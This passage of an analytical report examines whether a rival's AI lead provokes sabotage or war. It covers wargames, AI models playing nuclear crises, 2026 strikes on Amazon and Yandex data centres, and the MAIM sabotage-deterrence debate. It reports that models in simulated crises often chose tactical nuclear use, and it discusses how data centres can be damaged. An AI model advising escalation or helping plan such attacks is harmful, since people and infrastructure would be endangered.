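| Used a few nuclear weapons on Chinese forces on Taiwan | 1 | China lost its foothold; Taiwan did not become independent |

Two China teams opened the war with a high-altitude nuclear explosion, which can disable electronics over a wide area, so defeat was not the only reason teams used nuclear weapons.

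American nuclear superiority did not restrain the China teams. They knew that the United States could devastate their country and accepted the risk, whether the threat came from 300 warheads or 1,000. This counts against the prediction that superiority discourages challenges, at least for a government that thinks it is about to fall. Cancian also found no sign that American strikes on the mainland, or damage to China's nuclear systems, pushed the China teams to use nuclear weapons. That is evidence against Talmadge's fear of accidental escalation, although players in a game don't face a real commander's uncertainty about whether the loss of a radar is the start of an attack that could destroy the country.

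The stronger side could panic too. American and Japanese forces typically lost 270 aircraft and 20 ships in the first week, and two American teams wrongly concluded that they were losing the war. One team accepted a poor settlement, and the other used nuclear weapons.

Cancian warns that the probability of nuclear use cannot be inferred from the games, which deliberately played down politics, so seven out of 12 is not an estimate of what Chinese leaders would do. The organisers' model of the fighting also tended to give China early success followed by setbacks, so many of the crises came from the game's design. The games are a more reliable guide to when the China teams went nuclear, which was when a gamble was failing and they saw no tolerable way out, not because they were behind at the start. According to the report, American diplomacy did much more than nuclear threats to dissuade them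 from using nuclear weapons.

AI could sooner force the losing side in a war to choose between humiliation and nuclear use. If better AI let one side sink an invasion fleet in three days rather than three weeks, the other side's leaders would face that choice before diplomats had drafted a settlement offer.

### Games about technology races and AGI

The Atlantic Council's *Competitive Strategy Insights from Wargames Report* (2020) describes games in which American national security professionals chose which new technologies the US Army should invest in, and experts playing China and Russia reacted. The think tank concluded that a new version of the stability-instability paradox shaped the competition. In its usual form, the paradox is that rivals who cannot risk all-out war feel freer to compete by limited means. This conclusion is consistent with the idea that a technological lead pushes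 rivals towards covert or indirect methods. But specialists on China and Russia know the theory well, and may have played those countries as it predicts.

In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, players act as a president's senior national security advisers and discuss a crisis involving advanced AI. Someone playing the national security adviser leads the discussion. Girven writes in a RAND newsletter that staging such crises adds structured feedback to a policy field that is still largely speculative.

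*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. The players learned that China's Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company said its AI had crossed what the company regarded as the threshold for AGI, and asked for government support. The players had to decide whether to believe either timetable and what to advise.

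The players' advice depended on their beliefs about the technology. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though it would mean bypassing normal government procedures. The more important they thought the advantage would be, the more seriously they considered measures that would help American AI but might destabilize relations with China. Players who worried more about the dangers of AI itself were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing.

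This supports the conclusion from bargaining theory that beliefs about a breakthrough matter as much as the breakthrough. But Predd and colleagues did not randomly assign players' beliefs about a first-mover advantage, and players who already distrusted China may have been more likely both to believe in a decisive lead and to want tough measures. A better test would randomly tell half the teams that experts expect the advantage to last and the other half that experts expect it to fade within a year.

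All the participants also played advisers to an American president. The scenario shows how people in Washington might react to fear of losing first place, but not how China, the laggard, might react to the American company's announcement. RAND could learn that only by having people who know Beijing well play the Chinese side, and even they would be guessing.

In a second RAND scenario, Robot Insurgency, rogue AI agents carried out a worldwide cyberattack. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* that over four runs the players favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or someone else. Many also thought the United States lacked the means to respond. A laggard that sabotaged an AI company might therefore escape blame, but one that had done nothing might be punished for an accident like the Hugging Face break-in.

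### Would the public support an attack on a rival's AI?

Nobody seems to have published a large survey experiment on whether the public, or officials, would support attacking a rival's AI programme. The nearest substitute is *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (2013), in which Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks asked British and American respondents whether they would support striking a country that was developing nuclear weapons. In both samples, support was more than ten percentage points lower if the country was a democracy. If the same holds for AI, a democratic leader would get less public support for bombing data centres in another democracy than in China. The study doesn't cover the reverse case, in which an authoritarian country that is behind considers attacking a democracy that is ahead.

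One informal test, in the LessWrong forum post *conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, did ask about AI. Respondents read that a Chinese AI system had begun to improve itself rapidly and would soon control China's armed forces. Their advisers unanimously recommended an immediate strike with all available capabilities, and no more reliable intelligence would arrive in time. Respondents were asked whether they would authorise the strike. A yes would be weak evidence that people would choose a strike if some advisers disagreed or there was time to negotiate, because the story removed most reasons to refuse.

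Polls on AI weapons have measured support for a milder response, catching up. In a survey of 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025, Gallup found 39% in favour of developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 48% against. Support rose to 53% when Gallup asked respondents to suppose that other nations had built them first. Strong support roughly doubled, to 25%, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). Fear of falling behind therefore makes Americans more willing to join a race, but Gallup did not ask whether it makes them want to attack the front-runner.

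### Language models as players

Some researchers have replaced human players with AI models, which can play thousands of games at little cost. Kenneth Payne of King's College London (2026) had three leading models play the leaders of nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. In about 95% of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon.

Other researchers got a very different result. *When the world's at stake*, published in War on the Rocks, describes their simulated border crisis between two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue. The AI players carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. The researchers then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, tilting the balance slightly in its favour. The players avoided war again, this time without demonstrations.

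Results that change this much with the set-up are weak evidence about how governments would behave. A language model draws on what people have written about crises, including a great deal of strategic theory and fiction, so it may reproduce a familiar story instead of predicting what officials would do. Unlike those officials, it doesn't face restraint by the army, removal by a cabinet or the loss of a city. Such games are more useful for testing how the models might behave if a government used them as advisers in a crisis.

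## Attacks on data centres and other responses seen in 2025 and 2026

In 2026 Iran, Russia and Ukraine attacked data centres, which run online services and train AI. Unlike war games, these attacks are evidence of what governments do when the consequences are real. But all three countries were already at war, and none gave a rival's lead in AI as its reason. China is the only country close behind the United States in AI, and it has responded to the American lead mostly by renting, copying, smuggling and stealing technology.

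### Iran's attacks on Amazon

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. By 2 March, Iranian drones had hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged one in Bahrain. All three belonged to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing division. Banking, payment and delivery services failed across the region. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, the strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and the fire-suppression systems caused water damage.

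Amazon Web Services (AWS) divides each region into "availability zones" so that customers can keep working if one fails. In Bahrain the damage spread across several zones and exceeded what AWS had designed its services to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). In mid-September, more than six months after the strikes, AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in one of its three Emirati zones. Most customers had already recovered from backups in other regions.

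Iran's Fars News Agency said the country had targeted Amazon's Bahrain site to expose its role in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work, according to Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026). The US military does run some of its work on AWS, including Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence tasks, but it has not disclosed whether the strikes affected that work. Amazon said the Bahrain damage came from a drone that landed nearby, so Iran either missed its target or came up with its justification after the strike.

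On 21 July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles, in retaliation for alleged American strikes on a nuclear plant under construction, according to Euronews' *Iran's IRGC claims attack on Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). Amazon did not confirm the attack. Morales, in *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles*, found no effect on the company's services because it had long since moved its customers elsewhere, so any damage to the hub was largely symbolic.

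None of this suggests that American superiority in AI provoked Iran. Iran's strikes began a day after a large attack on the country, and Landymore (2026), in *Local Americans Beg Iran to Blow Up the Data Centers*, notes that the sites in the Emirates and Bahrain were not AI data centres. Iran was also firing at other targets across the region. The American military's use of Claude gave Iran one more reason to hit Amazon, but Iran would probably have targeted a cloud company that served its enemy anyway.

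### Iran's threat to the AI boom

Iran later threatened AI facilities specifically. By July it had threatened Stargate UAE, an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that the Emirati company G42 is building with OpenAI and other American companies. In October Mohsen Rezaei, Iran's top security official, warned that data centres and undersea cables in the region would be targets if the fighting resumed. On 30 November he told CNN that "this time we will also target artificial intelligence data centers".

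*Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (Cook, 2026) quotes him as saying that "the heart of the U.S. economy is now right under our feet". He predicted a stock-market crash worse than 1929's, which would hit the savings of every American family. He was probably exaggerating. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Amazon alone has committed $220 billion to infrastructure in 2026, so losing a few Gulf sites would affect the wider market mainly if investors decided that other sites were unsafe too.

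Rezaei threatened an attack only if Washington restarted the war, so the threat was deterrence rather than compellence. He did not ask the United States to slow its AI work. Iran was using American AI investment in the Gulf as a hostage, rather as Stalin's army held Western Europe hostage while only the United States had nuclear weapons. An AI lead can therefore give a weaker enemy something valuable to threaten, even if the conflict is not about that lead.

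Andreas Krieg, a security specialist at King's College London, thought the warning was also meant for Abu Dhabi, Riyadh and Doha, which might then urge Washington not to attack. He expected such threats to change the cost and location of AI investment in the Gulf without ending the region's ambitions. His comments appear in *伊朗警告：再开战将重击美国经济命脉* (文, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times.

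Stargate UAE's developers originally planned a campus of ten square miles. Reuters reported in September that the UAE was revising the plan after the Iranian attacks and considering smaller, dispersed sites with underground protection and better air defences. The same month, Microsoft promised to spend more than $10 billion on AI infrastructure in the Middle East by 2030.

It is harder to tell whether the threat has affected Washington. On 29 November, the day before CNN published the interview, President Trump said there should be no new attack on Iran until Israel had a stable government. That reason has nothing to do with data centres, but Rezaei had already made a similar threat in October.

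### Russia and Ukraine

Russia damaged at least six Ukrainian data centres in late September 2026, according to *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026). A strike on 23 September cut off fixed-line internet for about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv. Russia claimed that Ukraine's armed forces were using the data centres.

Ukraine replied with drone strikes. On the night of 7 October it hit a data centre at Sasovo, south-east of Moscow, that housed two of the three supercomputers Yandex, often called Russia's Google, uses to develop AI. Drones hit the company's Kaluga site the following night and its Vladimir site, which housed the third supercomputer, on the night of 10 October. On 14 October Ukraine struck an AI data centre that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was building at Balakovo. On 18 October it hit a data centre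 in St Petersburg that serves the social network VKontakte.

President Zelensky described the Yandex strikes as retaliation, telling reporters, "We always respond in kind." The strikes also continued a campaign in which Ukraine had already hit oil refineries and online retailers' warehouses. *Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026) calls them the first attacks on data centres in Ukraine's effort to undermine the Russian economy.

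Russia had no lead in AI for Ukraine to fear. A university aligned with the Kremlin estimates that Russia is as much as three to five years behind the United States and China, and the Council on Foreign Relations expects the strikes to have little effect on the global AI race. The strikes are relevant because cheap drones did so much damage to a country's AI industry, and because they set a precedent for targeting AI supercomputers in a war. Governments still don't know how a nuclear-armed state would respond to such an attack in peacetime, because Russia was already bombing Ukraine.

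The attackers gave these reasons:

| Date in 2026 | Attacker | Target | Reason the attacker gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 March | Iran | Three Amazon sites in the Emirates and Bahrain | The Bahrain site supported the enemy's military |
| 21 July (unconfirmed) | Iran | Amazon's hub in Bahrain | Alleged American strikes on a nuclear plant |
| Late September | Russia | At least six Ukrainian data centres | They supported Ukraine's armed forces |
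| 8–18 October | Ukraine | Five Russian data centres | Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres |

The timing of these attacks supports the reasons governments gave for them, though governments don't always give their real reasons. Each attack came soon after another attack or during a war, and none followed an AI breakthrough by the other side.

### Why data centres are easy to damage and hard to replace

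Data centres are large and hard to hide. The average one covers about 100,000 square feet, and those that train the most advanced AI can be far bigger. Unlike bombers, they can't be moved out of an enemy's range. An analyst quoted in the Associated Press article *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026) said Russia did not have enough air defences for its huge territory.

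A drone that causes only a small explosion can also ruin computers that the blast and flames don't reach. Yandex cools its computers with outside air, which fans pull through filters and past the racks. Specialists quoted in Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex's data centers could set back Russia's AI development* (2026) said that soot from a fire can travel the same way. Soot conducts electricity, so it can cause short circuits when it settles between the closely spaced lines on a circuit board. Smoke can also corrode the connections.

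Yandex has not disclosed how badly the supercomputers were damaged. Four specialists quoted by Meduza inferred the damage from how the buildings work, and they thought that cleaning the equipment could take months and replacing the chips years.

Yandex recovered its ordinary services much faster than it is likely to recover its AI capacity. It restored most key cloud services within days by using other data centres, and by 10 November it had restored access to about 97% of the affected customer data. The rest was permanently lost. Repairs could take up to six months, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). The three Yandex sites had a combined capacity of about 115 megawatts, which was about 11% of Russia's data centre capacity according to the same article, so the whole country has only about one gigawatt.

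The same attack would remove a much smaller share of capacity in the United States, which has tens of gigawatts. An attacker would have to destroy several gigawatts of data centres to remove 11% of it. But much of the training for the most advanced models happens at a few campuses, so an attacker who wanted to delay one company might need to hit only one or two sites.

The effect of an attack also depends on whether the victim can replace its chips. Yandex's supercomputers run on Nvidia A100s, American-designed chips that sanctions stop Russia from buying openly, whereas Amazon can order replacements. *UN adviser says AI data centres now major military targets* (Kitson, 2026) reports that a new facility can cost $25 billion and take years to build. A rich company can rent capacity elsewhere while it waits, however, and keep copies of its models in other places. Its engineers will also usually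 survive the loss of a building.

Sabotage is therefore a weaker tool for a laggard than the Russian case suggests. Ukraine did lasting harm because Russia was already short of chips, whereas an AI leader by definition has the most computing power. A strike on one campus might still delay the leader by months, which could change the outcome if the laggard were close behind and the race were nearly over.

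Distance also protected the American companies' data centres in the United States, since Iranian drones could reach Bahrain but not Virginia or Texas. However, a state with agents in the country could launch drones from trucks, as Ukraine did inside Russia.

### Violence by individuals

As far as the public record shows, the people who have attacked AI companies or data centres inside the United States were not working for a rival state. In 2021 a Texas man pleaded guilty to a plot, unrelated to AI, to blow up an Amazon data centre in Virginia. He hoped to knock out much of the internet and weaken the federal government, and he bought what he thought were explosives from an undercover FBI employee. A judge sentenced him to ten years in prison.

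In November 2025 OpenAI told staff at its San Francisco offices to stay inside after a threat that it linked to someone who had been involved in an anti-AI protest group. In April 2026 a man threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then went to the company's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Nobody was hurt, and police arrested a 20-year-old suspect. Prosecutors said his writings warned that AI would destroy humanity. A few days before that attack, someone fired at the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who supported a local data centre, and left a note that read "No data centers".

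The Altman attack fits the extinction doctrine, the view that whoever builds superintelligence will lose control of it. Someone who believes this has a motive to stop every company, and would single out the leader only because it is closest to building superintelligence. A narrower American lead would not reassure them, and might alarm them more if it made companies hurry. The Indianapolis shooting seems to have been about a local data centre.

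Most opposition to data centres is peaceful. In November 2026 American voters supported restrictions in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Landymore reports that after Rezaei's interview, Americans flooded social media with jokes inviting Iran to strike their local data centres, and that some posted the coordinates. These jokes are poor evidence of how people would react to a real attack on American soil, but an attacker might take them as a sign that the public would not demand retaliation.

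### China's responses to the American lead

China has more reason than any other country to react to the American lead, because it has the means to overtake the United States and American export controls are designed to stop it. So far, its companies have mostly responded by finding ways to get computing power or knowledge that Washington wants to keep from them.

Renting chips abroad has been the simplest response. American rules barred the sale of the best chips to China, but for years Chinese companies could legally use those chips in other countries. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with 80 terabytes of data on hard drives in their suitcases, and had used it to train AI on rented servers with Nvidia chips. That November the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, were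 training their newest models in South-East Asia.

Chinese companies have also trained their models on the outputs of American ones, a method known as distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping this, but the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party had reported in April 2025 that DeepSeek staff used aliases and fake accounts to extract outputs from American models. Distillation can cheaply bring a lagging company close to the leader, but a company that learns mainly from a rival's answers will struggle to overtake that rival.

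Smugglers supply some of China's AI hardware. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that they had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced it had broken up a network that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to the American server maker Supermicro over a much larger scheme to divert servers to China.

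Publicly known espionage cases are rarer. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted a former Google engineer of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and supercomputers. He was setting up his own AI company in China, so private ambition may explain the theft as well as a state plan would. The most serious kind of espionage, a state stealing a finished frontier model, might never become public.

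None of these methods damages American AI. They all depend on China staying close enough to benefit from copying and buying, as the Soviet Union did when Stalin's spies stole the design of the plutonium bomb. No public evidence links China to the destruction of an American data centre or the corruption of a training run. The Volt Typhoon hackers' access to American power systems could one day be used for such sabotage, but it dates from before the current race.

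China's most forceful response was economic. On 29 September 2025 the United States extended its export controls to companies at least half-owned by firms on its blacklists. Ten days later China, which refines most of the world's rare earths, announced broad controls on these metals, which are needed for products from chipmaking equipment to missiles. It singled out exports for advanced chips and for AI with military uses. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea on 30 October, both governments suspended their measures for a year.

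As in the 1941 oil embargo on Japan, a leader withheld something and its rival escalated. Unlike Japan, China could cut off something its rival needed, so it had a strong reply short of war. It was also responding to a new restriction rather than to the size of the AI gap. The episode counts as successful compellence by a state that was behind in AI, although China was ahead in what it withheld.

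A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month. The rule targets the overseas rentals that had let Chinese laboratories use Nvidia chips without importing them. The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. In early December Congress was considering stricter controls.

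In bargaining theory, a sudden loss of ground is far more dangerous than a slow one, and this rule might cause a sudden loss. If superiority provokes rivals, Chinese behaviour should become more drastic in the months after November 2026. Two weeks is too short to see any change. A sharp Chinese response would also be hard to interpret, because the rule is itself a hostile act and Beijing might retaliate whatever it thought of the AI gap.

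### What Chinese officials and analysts say about the lead

Chinese leaders admit that China is behind in AI. At a Politburo meeting in April 2025, Xi told officials to "recognise the gaps" and called for self-reliance. In July Li Qiang, the premier, warned a conference in Shanghai that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI. Chen Yixin made the same complaint when he warned about Mythos.

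These officials object to exclusion and dependence more than to the prospect of military defeat. They propose self-reliance, open models and international rules. These proposals also serve a country that is behind, because open models would give it the leader's technology for free. They may therefore not reflect what the officials fear most.

In January 2026 Lin Junyang, who then led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the probability that a Chinese company would overtake OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at 20% or less. He blamed a shortage of computing power, since American laboratories could devote far more of it to research while Chinese ones used most of theirs to serve customers. Lin described staying behind as a commercial and scientific disadvantage. His forecast could be a motive for drastic action if he expected the leader to gain decisive power in that time.

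The Global Times article on Iran's threat reports the view that a war could now hurt the United States in its capital markets as well as on the battlefield, because so much money is invested in AI. It also repeats an American description of the Gulf data centres as part of Washington's AI competition with China. A Chinese reader would see American AI as an expensive and exposed investment as well as a source of strength.

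Beijing's actions are better evidence of its expectations about AI than its speeches are. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told the country's largest technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. The government wanted them to use Chinese chips, even though they were weaker. It may also have feared hidden tracking features or wanted leverage in trade talks. But if it had expected its rival to make a decisive breakthrough within months, it would probably have let the companies buy every chip they could get.

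## Threatening sabotage to stop a rival's lead: the MAIM proposal and its critics

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, predicted that governments would threaten to attack data centres to stop a rival from pulling ahead in AI, and argued that the threat could keep the peace. It called this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack and survive the reply. No government has yet attacked a data centre for this reason. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

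### The argument for MAIM

If one state builds superintelligence and keeps control of it, that state may be able to dominate all others. If it loses control, the system may kill everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues expect other states to act before the project succeeds, because either outcome threatens their survival. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that promises would not help, since an American assurance that its superintelligence was only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia.

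Hendrycks and Khoja think the most likely route to dominance is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. They treat it as the clearest example of a project that would justify sabotage.

AI projects are also easy to damage. They need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings so large and hot that they are hard to hide underground. Security at most laboratories is weak, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. If every major power can sabotage the others' projects, none can expect a bid for dominance to succeed, so none should try. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore oppose an American crash programme of the kind Aschenbrenner favours. They think rivals would see it and would not accept either permanent inferiority or a serious risk of extinction.

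A worried state can escalate in steps. It starts by spying on the project. It can then sabotage the project covertly, for example by degrading a training run, and after that launch open cyberattacks. The next steps are physical strikes on data centres, which the paper considers probably unnecessary, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Escalating gradually gives the other side chances to back down.

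Hendrycks and colleagues think this situation will arise by itself but will be dangerous unless governments manage it. They propose that governments:

- tell one another which AI projects they would not tolerate and how they would respond;
- prepare cyberattacks in advance, so that they do not have to start with missiles;
- build data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people;
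- avoid hardening AI projects so much that rivals can no longer reach them;
- use inspections to tell dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services.

The fourth measure leads to an odd standard of security. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, Hendrycks's forum post introducing the paper, calls for security that stops terrorists from stealing a powerful model but still lets a rival superpower get in.

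### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A nuclear attack | A rival's AI project that looks close to giving it dominance |
| Threat | Destruction of the attacker's country | Damage to the AI project, and worse if that fails |
| Timing | After the enemy attacks | Before the enemy succeeds |
| Repetition | One large reply is enough | The attacker may have to strike again whenever the project recovers |
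| Risk of retaliation | The enemy has already attacked | The victim still has all its weapons, including nuclear ones |

In the April 2025 essay *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work. A nuclear attack is an unmistakable red line, the victim can see it coming and knows who launched it, the victim's own weapons survive, and its reply will almost certainly get through. The weapons do not launch themselves, and both sides understand all this. Wildeford and Delaney think MAIM clearly lacks four of the seven (the red line, visibility, a known attacker and shared understanding) and consider the other three doubtful.

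Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the comparison was only a teaching device. MAIM does not depend on retaliation, because states would disrupt a threatening project before it could harm them. A state can also expect sabotage of its project without knowing who might carry it out. They compare MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme.

That was in September 2025, before the attacks of February 2026 started a regional war. Iran was also the much weaker side, whereas MAIM depends on a laggard threatening a leader.

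### Whether rivals could see the danger in time

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that a rival's AI progress is hard to observe. Spies can count chips and data centres, but these may be poor guides to progress if better algorithms, model designs or ways of learning from data matter as much. He cites DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Progress may also come in bursts too short for anyone to react to, and spies would have to watch many laboratories at many sites. Spying can also raise tension, because what a government learns while checking for danger can help it win the race.

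An article from the Modern War Institute compares detecting an AI recursion with detecting the first Soviet atomic test in 1949. American and British aircraft collected radioactive particles from the test on paper filters, and even then some senior officials in Washington did not believe it. An AI recursion would leave no similar trace in the air.

A government that cannot observe a rival's AI work well may miss a real breakthrough or attack a harmless project. An alarm is especially likely to be false when breakthroughs are rare. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a rival has begun a recursion, that spies would notice a real one 90% of the time, and that they would wrongly report one 5% of the time. Only about 27% of their alarms would be right. If the initial chance were 20%, about 82% would be right. A state that attacks early, while the rival still has little to defend, will therefore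 be acting on its least reliable alarms.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility is dangerous, but argue that this is true of any race to superintelligence. They add that MAIM at least proposes inspections, and they expect an intelligence recursion to take months or years, long enough for rivals to notice.

David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, had already pointed out that the plan for inspections is circular. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence.) A state is supposed to win inspections by threatening to sabotage a dangerous project, but without inspections it cannot tell which projects are dangerous. It could make some other threat until the rival agreed to inspections, but Abecassis thinks this would be unprecedented and that states would resist it as blackmail.

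Recent statements from Google DeepMind show how unclear the red line could be. In October 2026 the laboratory reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. At the end of November, however, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI that helps build its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, The News International reported. A foreign intelligence service would have to decide which account to believe, and whether a fall from 88% to 40% would cross the line or only a fall to zero.

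### Whether sabotage would work and stay limited

Abecassis expects sabotage to delay AI projects rather than stop them. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can go back to the last good copy if something goes wrong. In two series of tabletop exercises, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both sides but never halted either, though he admits the sample is small.

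Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that sabotage would stay limited. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might choose to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war, and Washington might guess this and ignore their threats. Physical attacks would be riskier than cyberattacks. According to IAPS, China apparently has no long-range missile it could fire at the United States that Americans would know was non-nuclear.

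In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that defending against every kind of sabotage would take a developer so much time and effort that it would fall behind. They also defend vague red lines. For example, American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly where that line is, but no rival has tested it by bringing down the power grid.

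The power grid example is a good defence of ambiguity, but it also supports Hendrycks and Khoja's critics. If an ambiguous American threat has kept rivals from attacking the grid, it may also keep them from attacking American data centres, which share that grid. Deniable sabotage might avoid this problem, but it would make a poor warning. Hendrycks and Khoja want early attacks to warn the rival that it has crossed a line, and a developer that blames a failed training run on a software bug will not know it has been warned. Covert attacks can slow a project, but only open ones can reliably communicate a threat, and those are the ones that invite retaliation.

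Stealing the leader's model may be easier than sabotaging it. Wildeford and Delaney cite the likelihood of theft as a reason to doubt that any state would gain a decisive lead. In a comment on their essay, a defender of MAIM calls theft itself a maiming attack because it narrows the gap between the two states. By that definition, MAIM includes much ordinary espionage, and evidence of Chinese theft or copying would not show that China was prepared to destroy American AI.

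### Whether the threat would make a leader stop

RAND published the earliest major critique about a week after the proposal. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) objected that the threat was coercive and might not deter anyone. A state would lose its AI project whether it gave the project up or raced on and was sabotaged, so it might as well race on.

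Some numbers make the objection clearer. Suppose superintelligence is worth 10 to the leader, there is an 80% chance that sabotage will destroy the project, and giving up is worth nothing. Racing is then worth 0.2 × 10, or 2, so the leader races. To change its mind, the saboteur has to impose some extra loss, c, beyond the loss of the project. Racing is then worth

0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × c,

and the leader stops only if c is more than 2.5. If sabotage works only half the time, c has to be more than 10, which is as much as the prize is worth.

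So unless sabotage is almost certain to succeed, the threat has to include punishment. Abecassis reaches the same conclusion without the arithmetic, and warns that punishment is more likely to escalate than an attack confined to the project. Making stopping worth something to the leader can also change its mind. If the leader values a joint slowdown at 3, it will stop even if c is zero.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond to the charge of coercion by arguing that sabotage is self-defence and that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act. They also argue that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop the race. A rival that expects sabotage will have to spend heavily on protection, and it may avoid the riskiest methods, such as an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research autonomously. If it hardens its sites and refuses to talk, it will reveal its intentions.

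The last of these claims is doubtful, because there are innocent reasons to harden a data centre, such as protecting it from drone strikes like those that made the United Arab Emirates rethink its AI campus. A government that took MAIM literally might see similar precautions in Virginia or Guizhou as preparation for a bid for dominance.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He thinks MAIM gets the logic of the Cold War backwards because it relies on a standing threat to strike first, whereas peace then depended on the knowledge that a first strike would fail. He fears "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other with near-paranoia.

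Mazarr also disputes the premise that a single moment will force a rival to act, because he expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others. According to most reports he has seen, Chinese experts don't see a moment of profound disadvantage approaching. If he is right, MAIM's main danger is that it would lead governments to look for such a moment.

### What China would have to believe

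Oscar Delaney, writing for IAPS, breaks the prediction into three steps and estimates the probability of each, given that the earlier steps occur. For simplicity, he treats the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence | about 70% |
| China then delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage | about 60% |
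| The United States then backs down rather than risk a world war | about 60% |

Multiplying his estimates gives about a 25% chance that MAIM will work roughly as described, and about a 17% chance that China will carry out effective sabotage and the United States will not back down. Sabotage would therefore lead to confrontation about twice for every three times it led to restraint. Not all of those confrontations would become wars, but the ratio matters to anyone who wants to encourage MAIM rather than just predict it.

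The first step is uncertain because Chinese leaders may misjudge what American AI will do, or trust their nuclear weapons to preserve much of their power. The second is uncertain because, in a slow takeoff, China could hope to catch up by copying or theft instead of sabotage. IAPS adds that attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

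The third step depends partly on what China offers. Washington will probably escalate if China sabotages American AI while rushing ahead with its own, but a settlement is much easier if China fears superintelligence enough to slow down too. This fits the RAND objection, in which the leader stops racing once it values a joint slowdown more.

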